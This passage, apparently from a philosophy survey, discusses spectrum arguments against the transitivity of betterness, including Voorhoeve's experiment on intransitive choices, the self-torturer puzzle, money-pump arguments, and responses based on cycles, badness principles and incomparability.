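| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

Each option helps people who are worse off than those in the option above it and produces a larger total gain. Standard theories of justice therefore rank B above A, C above B and so on, whether they maximize total well-being or give priority to the worst off. Yet 58 percent of participants chose A over B at least two times out of three, 54 percent chose B over C, and 52 percent chose C over D. When the gains were further apart, fewer people favored the larger group, with 42 percent choosing A over C and 23 percent choosing A over E. In a majority vote, A would therefore beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A.

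Individuals also made intransitive choices. About 35 percent did so in the way the shortcut predicts and 5 percent in other ways, while 60 percent made none. Random slips would have produced both kinds of intransitivity equally often. The shortcut best fit the choices of 42 percent of participants, more than any other rule. Always helping the worst off was next, with 35 percent. The shortcut's share fell to 37 percent when the researchers assumed that everyone saw the same options as similar.

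The participants' explanations support this reading. One person chose A over B because it helped 21 more people and "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". The display may have encouraged this, since it showed the number of people in larger type than the health scores and did not state the gain per person. But Voorhoeve and colleagues point out that it also represented health by a long vertical line, and that most participants gave health a lot of weight in the other choices.

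### Whether explaining a judgment discredits it

Every judgment, including every correct one, has a psychological cause, so a psychological explanation discredits a judgment only if there is also reason to think the process behind it is unreliable in that case. Voorhoeve and colleagues mention a similar dispute about the belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Some psychologists attribute this belief to loss aversion, the tendency to be more strongly repelled by losses than attracted by gains. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm reply that the belief reflects a morally significant difference.

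The experiment provides such a reason, because choosing A over B conflicts with every standard theory of justice. There is no equally accepted theory of how to weigh the intensity of pain against its duration. The differences people ignore may not be comparable, either. The gain per person in B is 1.8 times that in A, but in Rachels's series intensity falls only slightly as duration increases a hundredfold. Someone who carefully weighed both intensity and duration could still conclude that the longer pain is worse. Similarity might make that judgment easier without being its only basis.

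Voorhoeve also cannot treat the circle as proof of a mistake, because Rachels and Temkin deny that such circles are mistakes. Voorhoeve and Binmore have a more independent reason to distrust Alice's preferences: they change with how the choice is presented to her. A similar test for the pain chains would draw people's attention to how neighboring pains differ in intensity. If people then stopped preferring the shorter pain, this would support Voorhoeve's explanation, and if they still preferred it, Temkin's would look stronger. Voorhoeve complains that Temkin has neither clearly described a suitable sequence nor provided proper evidence of how people respond to one. But without such evidence, we also don't know how far similarity affects these judgments.

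### A defense of the self-torturer

Tenenbaum and Raffman find the charge of bias implausible. They note that Tversky's subjects recognized their mistake once they understood it, whereas people who understand the self-torturer's situation do not revise their preferences, or do not know how to. But the contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that people who know about the inconsistency may still feel drawn to the same choices, and offer their method partly for that reason.

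Tenenbaum and Raffman also object that a shortcut can go wrong only if there is a correct answer for it to miss. Alice's preferences determine which trades between pain and money are acceptable to her and are not estimates of anything, so anyone who calls them mistaken has to explain what the correct trades would be. This objection is stronger for Alice than for the pain chains, because Rachels and Temkin make claims about which of two episodes is better, and such claims can be false.

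Tenenbaum and Raffman's own account starts from the difference between a single choice and a series of choices. In their example, Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems clear that he may accept. But if a fixed ranking requires the self-torturer to refuse a given step, it also requires her to refuse the same trade when it is offered only once. They want a theory that requires her to stop before the end of the series but allows her to accept any one of the trades on its own.

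They find it in what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article never prevents an author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more will not finish. The whole pattern is irrational, though no single decision to keep reading has to be. The self-torturer likewise wants both to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. She is rational if she stops at any setting acceptable on both counts. If she plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26 instead, with more money and a pain that feels the same, she has done nothing wrong.

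If this is right, Alice can keep her preferences between neighboring notches and still avoid agony. This would not show that "better than" is intransitive, since the account is about when it is rational to stop. Other philosophers doubt that the account explains even that. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that it fails in the self-torturer's own case. White (2017) finds it incomplete, and finds the same fault in the more common proposal that Alice should adopt a reasonable plan for when to stop and follow it.

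The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. On this view, more pain is worse, and the self-torturer does not need a vague boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lives. She should refuse any step whose added pain outweighs the money, even if it is the only step on offer. This fits well with the scores that Voorhoeve and Binmore want Alice to use, but it means Barry should sometimes refuse the $100,000.

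Grading helps less with another example from Tenenbaum and Raffman, in which every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer, so no cigarette is a worse choice than the one before. They argue that, on the orthodox theory, a smoker with stable preferences could rationally smoke every time or never, but could not rationally smoke a few and stop. Their argument depends on the next cigarette being worth as much to someone who has smoked a thousand as to someone who has smoked none.

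## Money pumps and other grounds for transitivity

When every step in a pain chain is the same size, the spectrum argument is valid, so anyone who keeps transitivity has to give up one of the judgments about pain. According to the Zeno reply, the loosely stated premises don't force anyone into a cycle, and according to the diagnosis of bias, the cycle is an error that people can correct. But someone may understand both and still accept every judgment in the cycle. Defenders of transitivity use money pumps to show that keeping such preferences would cost her money.

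### Twenty-six trades

Suppose a woman accepts all of Rachels's judgments about his series and always prefers what she judges better. She is about to suffer A, the year of agony, but a dealer can swap it for another experience in the series. She prefers Z, the 10^50 years of mild pain, so she pays $1 to swap A for Z. She prefers Y to Z and pays another dollar for Y, then another for X, and so on back to A. After 26 trades she faces A again and has lost $26, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

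The example assumes that each preference is worth at least $1 to her. If $1 is too much, a smaller price will do, because anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, as Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments*. She could also give up something other than money, as long as she cares about it.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C also violates transitivity, yet the pump does not work against her. This limit does not help Rachels and Temkin, since their chains are such cycles.

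### Foresight and an answer to it

A common reply is that the woman would foresee the loss and refuse the first trade. Rachels and Temkin give similar replies, which Handfield quotes in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. Rachels thinks a rational person would no more complete the circle of trades than throw her money away. He denies that she must always prefer what is better and act on that preference. Temkin thinks the pump shows only that, in certain circumstances, it is irrational to both keep such preferences and repeatedly act on them.

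But refusing the first trade protects her only if she then keeps A for good. Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump in which the dealer repeats any offer she refuses, up to a total of three offers. If she reasons backward from the last choice to the first, she accepts all three and loses money. Critics object that this reasoning requires her to trust her future rationality even after she has chosen irrationally. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) described another decision problem that avoids this objection, and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) presented a simpler pump that also avoids it.

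Gustafsson extends a pump of this kind to cycles of any length, so it applies to Rachels's series. The dealer announces 26 offers in advance and stops as soon as the woman accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps A for free.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus $1 | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | D |
| … | … | … |
| 25 | Y | Z |
| 26 | Z | A |

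The last column comes from working backward. At offer 26 she would take Z, because she prefers it to A. At offer 25 she would take Y, because refusing it would get her Z, and she prefers Y. By the same reasoning she would take X at offer 24, and so on back to B at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore lead to B, and she would rather have A and be a dollar poorer. So she pays $1 for A, which she could have kept for free, even though she knew the whole arrangement from the start.

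This version does not require her to assume that she will be rational after making a mistake. Suppose she could reach offer 26 without having made one. She would still be rational there and would take Z. But she could have predicted this at offer 25, so refusing Y was a mistake. She therefore cannot reach offer 26 without making a mistake. The same argument then applies to each earlier offer, back to offer 2, so refusing offer 1 is already a mistake.

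Resolving to refuse every offer won't help her if, as Gustafsson assumes, what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. At offer 26 she prefers Z to A, and her earlier resolution gives her no reason to keep A. Someone who thinks that rational people can stick to a plan against their current preferences will reject this assumption. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that she will probably never meet such a dealer.

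She could also say that paying for A when she could have kept it for free is a different and worse outcome than just having A and a dollar less. If that outcome is worse than B, she can refuse offer 1. Gustafsson allows people to distinguish such outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is not rational here. Like Voorhoeve's limit on relabeling options, this restriction stops people from explaining away every cycle.

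Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids backward induction. His character Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each, and a trader offers her strawberry for vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. By her own preferences, she is better off accepting each offer, whatever she does about the other two. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. The argument works only if her preferences between flavors do not depend on what else she owns and if accepting one trade does not influence her later choices. Dougherty admits that it does not apply to cycles among indivisible alternatives. Rachels's outcomes seem indivisible, because each is the whole of one person's experience, so Gustafsson's pump suits them better.

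Even Gustafsson's pump is an argument about preferences, so Rachels can still defend his thesis that betterness is cyclic by denying that a rational person always prefers the better option. But he then has to explain how judgments about what is better should guide that person's choices.

### A defense of cyclic preferences

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some cycles are rational. Fred plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He then remembers that he can get spaghetti for $4, which he likes much better, and an extra $2 hardly matters to him. For the same reason he prefers a veal dish, saltimbocca, at $6 to the spaghetti. But $4 does matter to him, and he does not like saltimbocca enough to pay that much more than he would for pizza. Baumann illustrates these preferences with the following numbers:

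| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Baumann thinks such a cycle need not be irrational when a person uses at least two criteria and at least one is "non-linear", as money is for Fred. A cycle based on taste alone would still be irrational. He distinguishes his argument from spectrum arguments because it needs only three options, does not depend on how the intensity of pain trades off against its duration, and concerns preference instead of betterness.

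The money column is the weak point. Going from $2 to $6 in two steps loses Fred 0.002 in utility, but going back in one step gains him 0.799. If each price had its own fixed disutility, the two small differences would add up to the large one, even if each further dollar hurt more than the last. So ordinary non-linearity does not produce cycles. Baumann answers that options have utility only in comparison with other options. But Fred's reasoning also looks much like the similarity shortcut.

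Baumann first replies to the money pump that Fred would refuse the deal once he realized what was going on. Gustafsson's pump is designed to defeat this reply. Baumann adds that the argument begs the question by assuming that people can always avoid intransitive preferences, and that similar pumps threaten intransitive indifference, which many philosophers accept. If the pump does reveal some irrationality, he says, that irrationality is blameless and inevitable. Whether it is inevitable depends partly on whether people can revise such preferences after reflection. Tversky's subjects typically regarded their own cycles as mistakes, which suggests that some people can.

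### Cycles leave nothing to choose

Voorhoeve bases his own case for transitivity on the need to avoid what he calls "dead ends", where every option is worse than some other and betterness cannot guide choice. Someone choosing among all 26 outcomes in Rachels's series would face a dead end even without a dealer, and foresight would not help. Voorhoeve does not rely on money pumps, and in his 2013 review he is sympathetic to Temkin's view that being open to one is not a sufficient reason to call someone irrational.

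Strictly, this supports only acyclicity, which is enough to guarantee that any finite set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other. Voorhoeve can accept this limit because he is sympathetic to Temkin's view that we should not expect transitivity where options are not fully comparable.

Handfield thinks dead ends are a serious problem for Temkin. If a rational person looks for an option that is not worse than any other and finds none, she might conclude that all choices are equally rational and pick excruciating torture at random. He asks Temkin and Rachels for a rule of choice that would prevent this.

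Gustafsson discusses one such rule, which lets a person choose an option unless some alternative is better than it and also better than everything it is better than. In a cycle of three options, she may choose any of them. In Rachels's series, the rule excludes A if Z is better than A and also better than every outcome that A is better than, as it would be if A were better only than other intense pains. So a person facing a cycle can sometimes still have guidance, but she needs a rule in addition to betterness, and this one does not reliably protect her from the standard money pump. Horta, in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, also argues that there are several ways to settle which option in a spectrum is best overall, none of which depends on whether betterness is transitive.

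### Chains of good and bad experiences

Someone who accepts cycles might also hope to divide outcomes into good and bad and never choose a bad one when a good one is available. Nebel argues that cycles undermine this division too. In one example, he adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome in his version of Rachels's series, where the pain doubles in length at each step. He supposes that this makes A, with its year of agony, neutral overall. By the usual judgments, each outcome is worse than the one before, but A is worse than Z.

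Some outcome near the start is surely bad overall, perhaps D, which has eight years of intense pain. Nebel's badness principle is that anything worse than something bad is also bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad, and the same reasoning applies to each later outcome through Z. A is worse than Z, so A must be bad too, but A was neutral. In general, if one outcome in a cycle is bad, all of them are.

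Another example is a sequence with both good and bad outcomes. The first outcome consists of a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure, and the last of three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. In between, the pleasures become more intense but shorter, and the pains become milder but longer. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. People who share Rachels's and Temkin's judgments should find the first outcome bad and the last good. But given the badness principle and a matching one for goodness, no cycle can contain both good and bad outcomes, so these people must reject the principles or deny that anything is good or bad.

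Rejecting them may be easier than Nebel suggests. If "bad" means worse than some neutral outcome, the badness principle is itself an instance of transitivity, because the neutral outcome is better than the bad one, which is better than the worse one. Nebel therefore defends the principle on other grounds, noting that adjectives such as "tall" behave the same way, since anyone taller than a tall person is tall by the same standard. He also thinks nobody could want one outcome and prefer a second to it without wanting the second.

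Temkin replies that not all adjectives follow this pattern. Someone could repeatedly add a lot of hair to a head while distributing the hair slightly less evenly each time. Each change might make the head hairier, but the head could end up with a six-inch bald spot and no longer count as hairy. Nebel answers that if the amount of hair affects which of two heads is hairier, it should also affect whether a head is hairy. He grants that none of his considerations is decisive. They do show that someone who accepts the pain cycle must revise more than a few comparisons.

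### Pains that cannot be compared

Handfield would keep transitivity and reject the claim that every pain in a chain is better than the next. He thinks that some neighbors are instead incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In his series of twelve experiences, an imagined subject, S, cannot decide between years of bad flu and a longer period of migraine. S will not trade either for the other, even for a small bonus. If S thought them equally bad, a small bonus should settle the matter.

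One such gap breaks the cycle but still leaves S's judgments violating transitivity. Suppose S accepts every other judgment. Migraine is then better than a sprained ankle, which is better than a bee sting, which is better than a mosquito bite. The mosquito bite is better than excruciating torture, which is better than the next item, and so on down to flu. By transitivity, migraine is better than flu, which makes the two comparable, so there must be at least two gaps.

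Suppose the second gap is between serious torture and mild torture. S then has two separate rankings, one running from migraine through the mosquito bite to serious torture and the other from mild torture to flu. He cannot rank anything in the first against anything in the second, because doing so would close one of the gaps. So he cannot say that the mosquito bite is better than mild torture, which is hard to believe. Moving the two gaps changes which experiences he cannot compare but does not remove the problem. With more gaps, he could rank more of the distant pairs, but he would have to reject more judgments about neighbors.

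This solution also gives up completeness, the principle that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Expected utility theory needs completeness as well as transitivity. The theory assigns each possible outcome o a utility u(o) and ranks a risky option X by

U(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes. Of any two such sums, either one is greater or they are equal. No utility function can therefore represent S's attitude to flu and migraine. Equal numbers would mean that any bonus he values should decide the choice, and unequal numbers would mean that one is better. Handfield thus preserves one axiom of the theory at the expense of another. Voorhoeve would not necessarily object, since he is sympathetic to the view that rationality does not require completeness.

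Incomplete preferences may also expose people to losses. If S were willing to swap incomparable options, he could trade flu for migraine and then migraine for a slightly worse flu. Handfield, following the economist Michael Mandler, proposes trading only for something strictly better. Gustafsson thinks money-pump arguments support completeness too, but he grants that a simple pump like this one does not force a loss, because S is free to keep the migraine.

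Nebel has a different objection. Neighbors in these chains are so alike that it is strange to call them incomparable. Some philosophers prefer to say that they are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. But Nebel thinks that if two outcomes are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one must be worse. In his last example, the first outcome is bad. If each later outcome is worse than the one before it or on a par with it, then each must be bad too, including the final outcome, which seems good.

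Andersson (2026), in *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments*, also argues that neither parity nor incomparability gives a satisfying response. He favors a more radical rejection of the claim about trade-offs between quality and quantity, although this seems to depart further from the intuition behind it. Someone who also wants to keep completeness cannot reject the claim any less radically, because if Z is better than A, at least one of the longer, milder pains in Rachels's series must be no worse than the pain before it.
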